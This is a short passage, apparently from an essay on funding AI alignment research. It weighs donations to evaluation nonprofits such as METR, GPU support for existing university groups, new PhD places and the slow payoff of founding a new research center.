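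Donors face a different choice, because the large labs don't need their money. For donors, the direct route means funding nonprofits such as METR. A donation is most useful when a company has agreed to give the nonprofit access but the nonprofit has too few people to use it.

At universities, the fastest way to use money is to support professors who already supervise alignment students. The six-year delay in training new people doesn't affect existing research groups. At Harvard's approximate price, four more GPUs would cost just under $90,000, not counting electricity or staff, and would double what the typical academic can use. New PhD places come next, if a good supervisor has time for the students. A new center is the hardest to justify. It might attract professors who would otherwise ignore alignment, but if it opened in 2027 and trained its own future professors, their first students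 would not graduate until about 2041.
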